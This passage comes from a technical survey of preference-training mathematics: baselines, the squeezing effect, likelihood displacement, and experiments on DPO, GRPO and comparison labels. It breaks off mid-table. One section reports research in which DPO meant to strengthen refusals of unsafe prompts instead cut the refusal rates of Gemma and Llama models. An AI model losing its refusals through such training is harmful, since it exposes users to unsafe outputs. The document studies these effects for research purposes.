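For ordinary rewards, *F-GRPO* (2026) derives the same pattern, with the sum of the batch's rewards in place of 1 − N·b. When this sum is positive, training can raise the total probability of correct answers while lowering the probability of correct answers that weren't sampled. *BroRL* (2025) shows that this side effect vanishes as the number of samples grows.

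Suppose a model has ten possible outputs, and a person sees outputs 3, 4, 6 and 8 and picks 4. The table gives each output's probability, in percent, before and after one update with α = 1. The "±1" column shows the result when the chosen output has a weight of +1 and each rejected output has a weight of −1.

| Output | Before | b = 0 | b = 1/4 | ±1 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 53.5 | 65.5 |
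| 2 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| 3 (rejected) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 (chosen) | 8.0 | 21.6 | 16.2 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 6 (rejected) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 8 (rejected) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All six absent outputs | 72.0 | 58.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 | 90.2 |

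With b = 1/4, the chosen output's probability doubles and the absent outputs all shrink by the same 4%. With b = 1, output 1 rises to 65.5% although the person never saw it, and the chosen output falls from 8% to 5%. The chosen output has zero weight at b = 1, so its logit gains only 0.24, compared with 1.2 for output 1. The ±1 scheme raises the chosen output by 7 points but output 1 by 13.5 points.

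These results are consistent with the rule that the baseline cancels on fresh data. Output 1 appears 1.6 times in an average group of four, and each appearance subtracts b from its logit. On average, this exactly offsets the lift output 1 gets from the baseline terms of all the candidates. Only 13% of groups lack output 1, as this one does. But if the candidates come from another model that rarely produces output 1, little offsets the lift, and it recurs at every step.

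### The squeezing effect

A single push-down term with weight −w on a rejected output m raises the logit of every other output k by αwπ_k, so the most likely of the other outputs gets the largest rise. The probability of m always falls, and that of the most likely other output always rises. Less likely outputs tend to lose probability even though their logits rise. Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, and first described it with Danica Sutherland.

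A small step changes the log-probability of another output k by approximately

αw·(π_k + π_m − Σ π_j²),

so k gains only if π_k is greater than Σ π_j² − π_m. The sum of squares is the chance that two samples from the model coincide, which is 0.23 in the ten-output example. If the update pushes down output 10, which has a probability of 0.005, only outputs above about 22% gain, and output 1 is the only one. If it pushes down output 1 itself, the threshold is negative and all the others gain. The more peaked the distribution and the less likely the rejected output, the fewer outputs gain.

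With α = w = 1, pushing down output 10 cuts its probability from 0.5% to 0.15%, while output 1 rises from 40% to 47%. Output 10 loses only 0.35 percentage points, so nearly all of output 1's gain comes from outputs that the update did not target. Pushing down output 1 with the same weight cuts its probability to 24.5% and distributes the lost probability among the other nine outputs. Fresh candidates are mostly outputs with high probability under the model. Reused candidates may be very unlikely under the current model, and they become even less likely as training pushes them down.

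Ren derives the effect for a softmax classifier with fixed features, in which training changes only the last layer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same setting and treats a push-down as ordinary training with a negative learning rate. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect without a neural network or any text, so the effect doesn't depend on the structure of language models.

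Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, offer a different proof, which assumes that only the rejected output's logit moves and that this output is already very unlikely. Under that assumption there is no squeezing. If the logit falls by δ, every other probability is multiplied by the same factor,

1 / [1 − π_m(1 − e^−δ)].

This factor is greater than 1, so the other probabilities all rise. The proof wrongly concludes that they fall, and its extension to whole sequences repeats the error. Lowering only output 10's logit by 1 would raise output 1's probability from 40% to 40.1%, not to 47%. Squeezing happens because gradient descent also moves the other logits.

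### Claims about collapse on fresh samples

Two other analyses apply squeezing to reasoning models that train on their own samples, with a program checking the answers. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a correct token that the model did not sample. It assumes that each token has its own logit and that the model learns from one sampled token at a time. If the sampled token's reward minus the baseline is A, the absent token's logit changes by −α·A·π, where α is the learning rate and π is the absent token's probability. Rewarding another token therefore lowers the absent token's logit, while penalizing a wrong token raises it by an amount that approaches zero as π shrinks.

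Wang and colleagues conclude from this that a correct but rare token can get stuck at a low probability. Once it is too rare to appear in a typical batch, it gets no direct reward, and penalties on wrong tokens barely raise its probability. They call zero probability an absorbing state, meaning that training cannot leave it.

Wang and colleagues state that rewarding one token always lowers the probability of an absent one, but their proof shows only that the absent token's logit falls. In the b = 0 column above, which shows such an update, outputs 5, 7 and 9 all gain slightly in probability because the logits of outputs 1 and 2 fall further. The proof also covers only the steps on which the correct token is absent. When that token does appear, its logit rises by almost α·A. Averaged over fresh samples, its logit rises whenever its expected reward is above the model's average, though at a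 rate proportional to π. The expected gradient therefore still points the right way, and the trap results from drawing too few samples.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren et al., 2025) analyzes one position in a GRPO update, leaving out clipping and the KL penalty. It argues that rewards and penalties both favor the most likely token. Rewards reinforce it most often because the model samples it most often. Through the squeezing effect, penalizing a token lifts the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token gains most unless it is the one penalized. The claim about rewards counts only the upward pushes, and if every token earns the same reward, the zero-mean identity makes the expected change zero.

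Peng and colleagues also show how concentration reduces variety. Among K independent samples, the expected number of distinct tokens is

Σ [1 − (1 − π_k)^K],

which approaches 1 as one token takes all the probability. The same formula applies to whole outputs. Four samples from the ten-output model contain 2.9 distinct outputs on average before the update and 2.2 after the update with b = 1. A person who compares samples from the updated model therefore has less to choose from.

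### After the candidates diverge

With b = 1/N, the weights in a group sum to zero, so absent outputs keep their logits. A language model, however, has a separate set of logits for the next token after every prefix, the text written so far. At each prefix, only the weights of the candidates that begin with it count. If those weights sum to W, the logit of a next token v that none of these candidates contains changes by

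−α·π(v | prefix)·W.

Suppose a person asks whether a bridge is safe and sees four answers, beginning "Yes, it", "Yes, but", "No, it" and "No, the". The person picks the first, and the baseline b is 1/4.

| Prefix | Candidates that share it | Total weight | Logits of absent next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0 | Unchanged |
| "Yes," | Chosen and one rejected | +0.5 | Fall |
| "No," | Two rejected | −0.5 | Rise |
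| "No, the" | One rejected | −0.25 | Rise |

The group's weights balance only at the start, where the candidates share a prefix. Where only rejected candidates remain, every weight is negative and squeezing returns. If four 24-token continuations share their first two tokens and all differ at the third, each rejected candidate has its own prefix for the last 21 positions. Suppose that at one of these positions the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.6, but the rejected text contains a different token. With α = 1, each update then raises the most likely token's logit by 0.15.

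On fresh samples this also averages out, because the rejected text contains the favorite token about 60% of the time, and the update then pushes that token down. If the text comes from an older distribution μ, the baseline b contributes an expected change in a token's logit proportional to b·[π(v | prefix) − μ(v | prefix)]. Tokens that are more likely under the current model π than under μ are pushed up further, so the gap widens with each step. The runaway described earlier for reused choices now happens at every position in the text.

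Training makes the model more predictable in texts that people reject, but also less likely to start such texts. The greater predictability could still carry over to other texts, because the same parameters predict the next token in every context. Ren shows that pushing down one response can affect others, and that the effect depends on how similar the model's parameters make the two contexts.

### Ren's puzzle about paired updates

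Ren also analyzes an update that raises a chosen output and lowers a rejected one by the same weight, for the same prompt. This is the b = 1/N update for N = 2. In the simple classifier, the two normalization terms cancel, so only the logits of these two outputs change. Ren points out that the squeezing effect should therefore disappear, but it persists in DPO. The probabilities of most responses he tracked fell, while the most likely token at each position became even more likely.

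Ren's explanation is partly that the chosen and rejected texts diverge. In his example, the chosen answer begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe". He says that only the first token's contributions cancel in full. At the second token, the normalization terms also cancel, because the model predicts both "think" and "don't" after "I". From the third token on, the prefixes differ and the cancellation weakens.

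The other part is that upward and downward pushes accumulate differently, which he sums up as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." If people name different favorite video games, the upward pushes are spread over several plausible answers and flatten the distribution, but downward pushes on many different answers all raise the answer that is already most probable. Over a whole dataset, small effects from the rejected answers to other prompts can add up and outweigh the direct push on a chosen answer.

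To test this, Ren trained a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it, using random chosen and rejected sequences of equal length. Training on chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter, and training on both kinds made them more peaked. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks because Ren drew both kinds of sequence from the same uniform distribution, so the upward and downward pushes on a token are equally strong on average. Random differences in how often each token appeared in the two kinds could also have made some logits much larger than others.

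*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that in the classifier with fixed features, paired training never lowers the chosen output's probability, so squeezing alone cannot explain why that probability often falls in DPO. The b = 1/N update with one logit per output also always raises the chosen output's probability. The paper found that the probability can fall in DPO even after training on a single prompt with one-token answers, where there are no later tokens to diverge and no other examples to interfere. Ren's mechanisms may add to the fall in long texts, but they can't explain this case.

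### How a rejected output can pull down the chosen one

*Unintentional Unalignment* attributes this to training changing the features too. The features form a hidden vector, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text so far. Each token also has its own vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden vector. A paired update moves the hidden vector along W₊ − W₋, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose vector points in that direction, including tokens that nobody compared.

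Suppose the chosen token's vector is (3, 1), the rejected token's is (3, 2) and a third token's is (0, −2). The chosen vector minus the rejected one is (0, −1). If the hidden vector moves by this amount, the chosen token's logit falls by 1, the rejected token's falls by 2 and the third token's rises by 2. The margin between the chosen and rejected tokens has grown as intended, but the probability has moved to the third token. Training also changes the token vectors, which helps the chosen token, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

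The paper uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen output's probability. According to its theory, the fall is larger when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors. The difference between the vectors then points mostly away from what they have in common, which may be the meaning that made the chosen token a good answer. This could explain why training models to prefer "No" to "Never" moved some probability to "Yes" in the paper's experiments.

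For longer answers, the similarity score is computed from the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions of each answer. It equals the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score predicts a larger fall. The score gives equal weight to every pair of positions. It is an approximation because the derivation treats every hidden vector as a free parameter, while the hidden vectors in a real network share parameters.

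When one of N single-token outputs is chosen and b = 1/N, the hidden vector moves in proportion to the chosen token's vector minus the average of the rejected tokens' vectors. Adding more rejected candidates doesn't remove the problem if they all resemble the chosen one, because their average will resemble it too.

### Risks of suppressing N−1 samples

A model's samples for one prompt often resemble each other, and several may be good. With fresh data, a good answer that loses in one group can win in another. Long texts rarely repeat in a fixed dataset, so when a group contains four equally good answers, the three that weren't chosen are only ever pushed down, and each further pass over the data pushes them down again.

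Log-probability also has no lower bound, so with constant push-down weights, the loss on reused data has no minimum. Upward and downward pushes on an output's logit are both proportional to 1 − π. An upward push therefore fades as the output becomes certain, while a downward push is strongest when the output has little probability left to lose, because the factor approaches 1 as the output becomes rare. With b = 1/4, lowering a text's probability from 10^−10 to 10^−20 reduces the loss by 5.8, although the model would almost never produce the text in either case.

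The probability that training removes may go to outputs that nobody has judged. In the ten-output example with b = 1, the share held by the six outputs that weren't sampled rose from 72% to 90%. These outputs may be better or worse than the rejected candidates, since the human's pick gives no direct information about them. A language model has far more unjudged outputs, and those that gain are often ones that already had high probability or whose features happen to align with the update.

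How much these risks matter depends partly on the total downward weight. With b = 1/N, each rejected candidate has weight −1/N, so the total is (N−1)/N, which is below 1 and equals the chosen candidate's weight. If each rejected candidate instead gets −1, the total is N−1, which for sixteen candidates is 15 instead of 0.94. With a weight of +1 on the chosen candidate and α = 1, an output absent from the sample with a probability of 0.4 then gains 5.6 on its logit in one update. This multiplies its odds relative to an absent output of negligible probability by about 270. With b = 1/16, those odds would not change.

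## Experiments on baselines, number of candidates and comparison-only training

On fresh samples, changing the baseline affects only the noise in each update. But each update changes which outputs the model samples next, so early noise can affect where training ends. The clearest evidence comes from problems with only a few possible outputs.

### Equal expected gradients, different results

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) trained a model with three possible outputs, which earned fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The best output started with a probability of 0.6%, the second-best with 12% and the worst with 88%. The variance of the gradient estimate is a parabola in the baseline b, with its minimum at b*, so baselines equally far above and below b* give the same variance. They also give the same expected gradient. All 15 training runs with b* + 0.5 ended at the best output,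 but some runs with b* − 0.5 and some with b* itself settled on the output worth 0.7.

These experiments used the natural policy gradient, a variant that here adds α(r − b)/π(y) to the logit of the sampled output y. If r is above b, the model becomes more likely to sample y again, even if y is mediocre. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A higher baseline discourages it. If b lies between the two highest rewards, every sample makes the best output more likely, because sampling the best output raises its logit and sampling any other output lowers that output's logit. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to the best output with probability 1 in this problem, while b* can fail.

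*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains how a run can get stuck forever. This can happen when all rewards are positive, there is no baseline, and the model happens to draw the same mediocre output many times in a row. Each draw raises that output's logit by at least a fixed amount, so the combined probability of all the other outputs shrinks exponentially, sometimes fast enough that the model has a real chance of never drawing any of them again.

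If the baseline is the model's current expected reward, r − b approaches zero as one output's probability approaches 1. The combined probability of the other outputs then falls no faster than 1/t after t draws, so the model is certain to draw one of them eventually. Mei and colleagues prove that training with this baseline reaches the best output with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so reduced variance can't explain why the baseline helps. Training can still be slow. In one simulation with 20 outputs and very noisy rewards, the second-best output started with 88% of the probability, and the model needed about 8 million updates to move away from it.

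The natural policy gradient exaggerates the problem because it divides by π(y), which makes updates from rare outputs very large. With the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that a model with two outputs converges to the better one, although in their tests a negative baseline could keep it near the worse one for a long time. They also used the natural gradient to train an agent to find goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1 in a grid of four rooms. On average over 50 runs, the agent's behavior became predictable sooner with lower baselines, and with b* − 1 the agent got stuck without reaching any goal.

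The same reasoning applies to one-of-N choices. Suppose a model produces a good output, A, 1% of the time and a worse one, B, 99% of the time. About 96% of groups of four contain only B, so the person must pick B. The total weight on B in such a group is 1 − 4b. With b = 0 the update makes B even more likely, while with b = 1/4 it leaves the model unchanged. About half the time, the first twenty groups contain no A. With one logit per output and a step size of 1, those groups reduce A's probability from 1% to 0.7% if b = 0. The expected update is still the same for both baselines, because b = 0 increases A's probability more when A does appear.

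### Baselines for language models

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues compared several baselines on Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. The rewards were scores from a reward model they had trained on human comparisons. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred the trained model's output to the original output in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
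|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Leave-one-out, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Best sample only, out of 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| Best sample only, out of 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient, learned baseline for each token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Leave-one-out with four samples beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but the baseline is only one of several differences between them. PPO also treats each token as a separate action, limits the size of updates and uses its value function in a way that reduces variance but adds some bias. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied these parts separately, the reward fell as PPO relied more on the value function, while removing the limits on updates made little difference. The moving-average and learned baselines are a closer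 comparison, and their results differ by only 0.3 to 3 points. The PPO run on Llama may also have gone wrong, since its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out with four samples.

The "best sample only" rows are more relevant to human picks. They show RAFT, which imitates the highest-scoring sample and ignores the rest, corresponding to b = 0. Averaged over the three columns, leave-one-out beat RAFT by 5.3 points with two samples and 2.4 with four. We would expect this drop if rejected candidates are worth less in larger groups, although on summaries the advantage grew from 2.1 points to 4.7. Leave-one-out also uses the size of each reward, which both RAFT and a one-of-N choice discard, so the baseline may not explain the whole advantage.

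Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, considered that study's tuning limited and ran a much larger study. They compared sixteen algorithms on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, in more than 3,500 training runs. The tasks were summarization and dialogue. The rewards were again numerical and came from a reward model or, in one of the summarization tests, from a formula that combined word overlap with a length penalty. The best methods included REINFORCE with a baseline, GRPO, DPO, IPO and best-of-N cloning, which imitates only the winning sample.

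This result suggests that a model can do well without push-down terms, but the test was too coarse to detect a modest benefit from them. The final comparison used 200 prompts per method, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The judge, a larger Gemma model, was right only 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 54%. Many methods also did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so a lower one might have changed the ranking.

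Venkatraman and colleagues tested baselines more directly in 2026 by keeping the rest of the policy training the same. They trained 4-billion-parameter models on puzzles, code and formal mathematics, where a program supplied the reward. With groups of eight answers, a value function that predicted the reward at each token gave better results than the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles. With groups of four, the value function did slightly worse than the group mean at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and clearly worse on Sudoku.

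Giving the value function more information changed the ranking, and it then beat the group mean on every task where the two were compared. The extra information was the solved grid on Sudoku, and the other three responses and their rewards on the program task. The model being trained did not receive it. These baselines give the same expected gradient, and the better ones predicted more of the variation in reward, so the improvement probably came from less noisy updates. The experiments used only two or three runs per method, and the value function required extra computation.

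Venkatraman and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the leave-one-out and value baselines, starting with leave-one-out alone and shifting weight to the value function as its predictions improved. The mixture did better than the ordinary value function on all four tasks. It eventually gave the value function more weight on Sudoku than on any other task, although the value function had performed worst there when used alone. They suspect that the value function's poor early predictions had slowed learning and that the model never fully recovered.

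A learned baseline has less to improve with one-of-N choices, because the average label for each prompt is already known.

### Adding more rejected candidates

In their work on recommendation, Chen and colleagues varied how many randomly drawn titles served as rejected candidates. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the trained Llama 2 model named the right item.

| Loss | Rejected titles | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
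|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO | 1 | 63.4 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| DPO on three pairs | 3 | 64.1 | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| Softmax choice loss | 3 | 64.8 | 52.6 | 66.6 |

With the softmax choice loss, accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points when the number of rejected titles increased from one to three. On LastFM, accuracy kept improving up to fifteen rejected titles, the most Chen and colleagues tried.

Most random titles are easy to rule out, so drawing more of them makes it more likely that at least one is a serious rival. This may be why the gains level off later than we might expect from equally good candidates, where a pick against three rejected ones already carries 80% as much information as a pick against fifteen. More rejected titles also increase the weight on the chosen one at the start of training, from 0.5 with one rejected title to 0.94 with fifteen, so some of the gain may come from raising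 the chosen title's probability more strongly. The extra titles require no human effort.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, compared ways to use three rejected answers. They trained Llama3-8B on 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models, and treated the answer with the highest GPT-4 score as the chosen one. In place of a reward, they used p, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. Writing p_w for the chosen answer and p_1 to p_3 for the rejected ones, two of their losses were

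separate: −Σ log σ(p_w − p_i)

merged: −log σ(3p_w − p_1 − p_2 − p_3).

The merged loss did slightly better than training on one randomly selected rejected answer. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, was 21.6%, compared with 19.1%. The separate loss reached 5.1%, barely above the 3.3% of the model before preference training. On MT-Bench, a smaller test scored from 1 to 10, the three methods were much closer, at 6.16, 5.96 and 5.84 in the same order.

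Xie and colleagues conclude that the loss should combine the rejected answers rather than treat them separately. Such a large difference in results is surprising given the formulas. When all four values of p are equal, the two losses give exactly the same update. If the chosen answer's p is 0.1 higher than each of the others, the merged update is only about 10% smaller. The losses differ more when the gaps are wide, but the gap in p can never exceed 1. The paper reports only one result per method, so the collapse on Arena-Hard could be due to an unstable training run and is weak evidence against separate terms.

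Their other losses used both the winner and the order of the rejected answers. None beat the merged loss, and their Arena-Hard win rates ranged from 5.4% to 14.6%. Xie and colleagues infer that knowing the best answer is enough, which agrees with Tang and Feng's result for groups of five. However, GPT-4's scores contain errors, and they may be least reliable for ordering three mediocre answers.

The main evidence on group size for samples from the current model is the table from Ahmadian and colleagues. Increasing the number of samples from two to four raised the average win rate of leave-one-out by only 0.6 points, and its win rate for Pythia on dialogue fell by 3.9 points. The average for imitating the best sample rose by 3.5 points. A larger group also gives imitation a better example to copy, because the best of four samples is better than the best of two. Together, these experiments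 don't establish a group size at which the gains stop.

### Comparisons in place of scores

Yu tested how much worse a model performs when it learns from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The tasks were simulated control problems, such as making a robot run or landing a spacecraft. Attempts ran in groups of eight, all starting from the same state. At each step, the training program compared every pair of attempts still running and recorded which went on to do better. It based these comparisons on the simulator's reward, which the learning algorithm never received. Yu wrote down the main tests and decision rules before the runs.

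The table gives the average final return over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher is better, so −86 is better than −128.

| Task | Comparisons | Comparisons, learned baseline | Numerical rewards, GRPO | Reward model from comparisons, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,481 ± 162 | 2,196 ± 523 | 1,622 ± 208 | 2,371 ± 690 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 1,881 ± 414 | 2,114 ± 171 | 1,914 ± 417 | 1,827 ± 162 |
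| LunarLander (landing) | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 | 252 ± 13 | 205 ± 11 |
| Acrobot (swinging up an arm) | −128 ± 94 | −86 ± 3 | −129 ± 93 | −208 ± 110 |

Comparisons did about as well as numerical rewards when both methods assigned credit in the same way. None of the differences between the first and third columns is statistically significant, but the runs varied so much that Yu could show the two were nearly equal only on LunarLander. On HalfCheetah, PPO with numerical rewards reached 4,488, about three times the return from comparisons. GRPO also scored far below PPO despite using numerical rewards, so most of the gap must come from something other than comparisons.

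The learned baseline in the second column predicts the result of a comparison from the two attempts' current states, before their next actions. Because it learns only from earlier batches, it doesn't change the expected update. It raised the return on HalfCheetah by about half, which is good evidence that reducing noise can matter when training on comparisons. Yu also tried replacing the observed comparisons with a learned model's predictions. On HalfCheetah, the agent learned fastest with this method for about 1.2 million steps, then got worse and ended at 798, because it had learned to exploit the model's errors.

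Fitting a reward model to the same comparisons was significantly worse only on LunarLander. There the learned reward reproduced 70% of the comparisons, while on the running and hopping tasks it reproduced at least 99%. The reward model assigned a reward to each step, and the sum of these rewards had to account for each result. Reward models for text usually score a whole answer at once, so they may not have this weakness.

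The distribution of comparisons also mattered. On HalfCheetah, comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10% of the labels and kept 99% of the return. Comparing each attempt with only one other at every step used about 15% of the labels but kept 81%. A single comparison gives an attempt a weight of +1 or −1, which is noisier than an average over several opponents.

In a separate test, Yu asked language models to judge written descriptions of LunarLander attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with the simulator on 65.7% of pairs when it ranked the descriptions, but on only 55.3% when it scored each one from 0 to 10, counting ties as half right. Half of the pairs had tied scores. Part of the remaining disagreement arose because the simulator gave no landing bonus to craft that stood still on the pad with their engines firing slightly, a rule the judge's instructions didn't mention.

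### Wrong labels

The effect of wrong labels depends on which comparisons they affect. If each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of everything else, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 25% errors, the expected update is half as large but individual updates are as noisy as before, so training needs about four times as many comparisons for the same precision. If errors occur mainly in comparisons between nearly equal outcomes, comparisons with a clear winner keep almost their full weight.

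Position bias is the tendency to favor an option because of its place in the order, such as the first one shown. If the order of presentation has nothing to do with quality, this bias shrinks the expected update but doesn't change its direction. Yu argues that the expected update is unchanged, which is true only of its direction. If position alone decides a fraction β of the labels, those labels contain no information about the outcomes, so the expected update is multiplied by 1 − β. Such labels are wrong half the time, so an overall error rate of 25% means β = 0.5, which halves the expected update, as independent errors at the same rate would.

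In the LunarLander experiments, each type of error affected about 25% of the labels. Independent errors reduced the average return from 262 to 70, while errors near ties left it at 258 and position bias at 250. Independent errors and position bias shrink the expected update by similar amounts, so the shrinkage can't explain why only independent errors were so harmful. The learned baseline kept the return at 259 or above under every type of error without changing the expected update, which suggests that noise in the updates caused the large drop in return.

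Acrobot with the learned baseline did not follow this pattern. The return was −101 with independent errors and −142 with position bias, although one failed run out of ten strongly affected the second figure.

Errors near ties can also harm training more than the theory suggests if most comparisons are near ties. Yu trained agents on comparisons from a language model that was given an extra requirement, to land on the left half of the pad. In the first version, every attempt during training crashed. Early on, nearly all the comparisons were between two crashes, and the descriptions of the attempts did not mention speed or whether the legs had touched the ground. With better descriptions, 99% of the attempts that did not crash ended on the left, but only 27% of all attempts landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons were always correct. The language model's choices were still close to random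 when two crashes were about equally bad.

Suppose a fraction β of one-of-N picks depends only on position, and the developer shuffles the candidates. The choice probability becomes (1 − β)p(y) + β/N. On fresh data, the constant β/N cancels as a baseline would, so the expected update shrinks but keeps its direction. But it doesn't cancel on reused data with b = 0, so the model partly learns to imitate the old model. In the A/B/C example with β = 0.4, the best output's final share falls from 34% to 25%.

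### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies b on real one-of-N human choices. Their labels or rewards came from reward models, programs, simulators and language models, or from users' choices paired with random alternatives. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same human picks with b = 0, b = 1/N and larger values, tune the step size separately for each, and ask people to compare the results. With fresh groups of four, the test would have to be large, because changing b from 0 to 1/4 should help only about as much as collecting a third more picks. With reused picks, the difference could be much larger, because the baseline then also changes what the model learns.

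## Experiments on the side effects of training against rejected outputs

Win rates and test scores don't measure how training changes the probability of each output. Researchers who tracked individual outputs often found that the chosen one became less likely, sometimes while an answer with the opposite meaning became more likely. Others found that a model can learn well from its mistakes alone.

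### Chosen outputs that lose probability

For *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied preference training with single-token responses. The model answered whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They first trained the model to give the preferred token, such as "No", and then ran DPO on one prompt to make it prefer that token to another, such as "Never". The table gives the preferred token's probability at the start of DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

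| Model | Preference | Start | After largest fall | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
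| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

These are cases of likelihood displacement, though some are harmless. The probability of Llama's "Yes" fell almost to zero, but the tokens that replaced it were the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the outputs that gain probability are much worse than the chosen one, as when training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The table shows the lowest probabilities reached during training, so some may have recovered later.

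The next experiment used full-length answers and was closer to one-of-N choices. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two answers to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both were of the same type, a reward model picked between them. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts that Razin and colleagues had held out of training.

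Picking the winner at random among answers of the same type had a similar effect, so the reward model's preferences don't explain the result. A person who must choose one of four good refusals creates the same kind of data, and training on it would make the other three less likely.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether their similarity score, which compares the hidden vectors of the two answers, predicts displacement. They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, by score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs. Training on higher-scoring groups lowered the chosen answers' probabilities more, and training on the lowest-scoring groups raised them. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. But the similarity score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, so length may explain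 part of its ability to predict displacement.

### Rephrased and unrelated answers

Ren tracked 500 training examples while small models trained on preferences between chatbot answers, along with texts not used in training, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers. During DPO, rephrasings of the chosen answer lost probability faster than the chosen answer itself, because training directly pushed up only the original wording. Rephrasings of the rejected answer lost probability even faster. Meanwhile, the summed log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in a chosen answer rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

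Mouiche and Bahi report similar changes in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. DPO lowered the average log-probability of chosen answers by 11.9, of rejected answers by 26.4, and of unrelated answers, which were not part of any comparison, by 27.6. A fall of 11.9 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely.

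The effect varied greatly between models. On the same dataset, the chosen answers' average log-probability fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B and by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared one DPO step on a single pair with one step on a whole dataset. The single-pair step made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The probabilities of most other answers barely changed, though an answer that resembled the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. The step on the whole dataset made many chosen answers less likely, which they, like Ren, attribute to the combined side effects of other pairs. But even one pair can do harm if its two answers are close in meaning, as with "No" and "Never".

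### Learning from mistakes alone

Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that preference training benefits both from terms that lower the probability of some outputs and from samples drawn from the current model. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, drawing eight new answers per problem and checking each one automatically. One version of the training only raised the probability of right answers, while another went further than the 2024 study by only lowering the probability of wrong ones.

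If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, these are REINFORCE updates with baselines of 0 and 1. A third version gave right answers a weight of 0.1 and wrong ones −1, which corresponds to a baseline of 0.91. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training | Baseline | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
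|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
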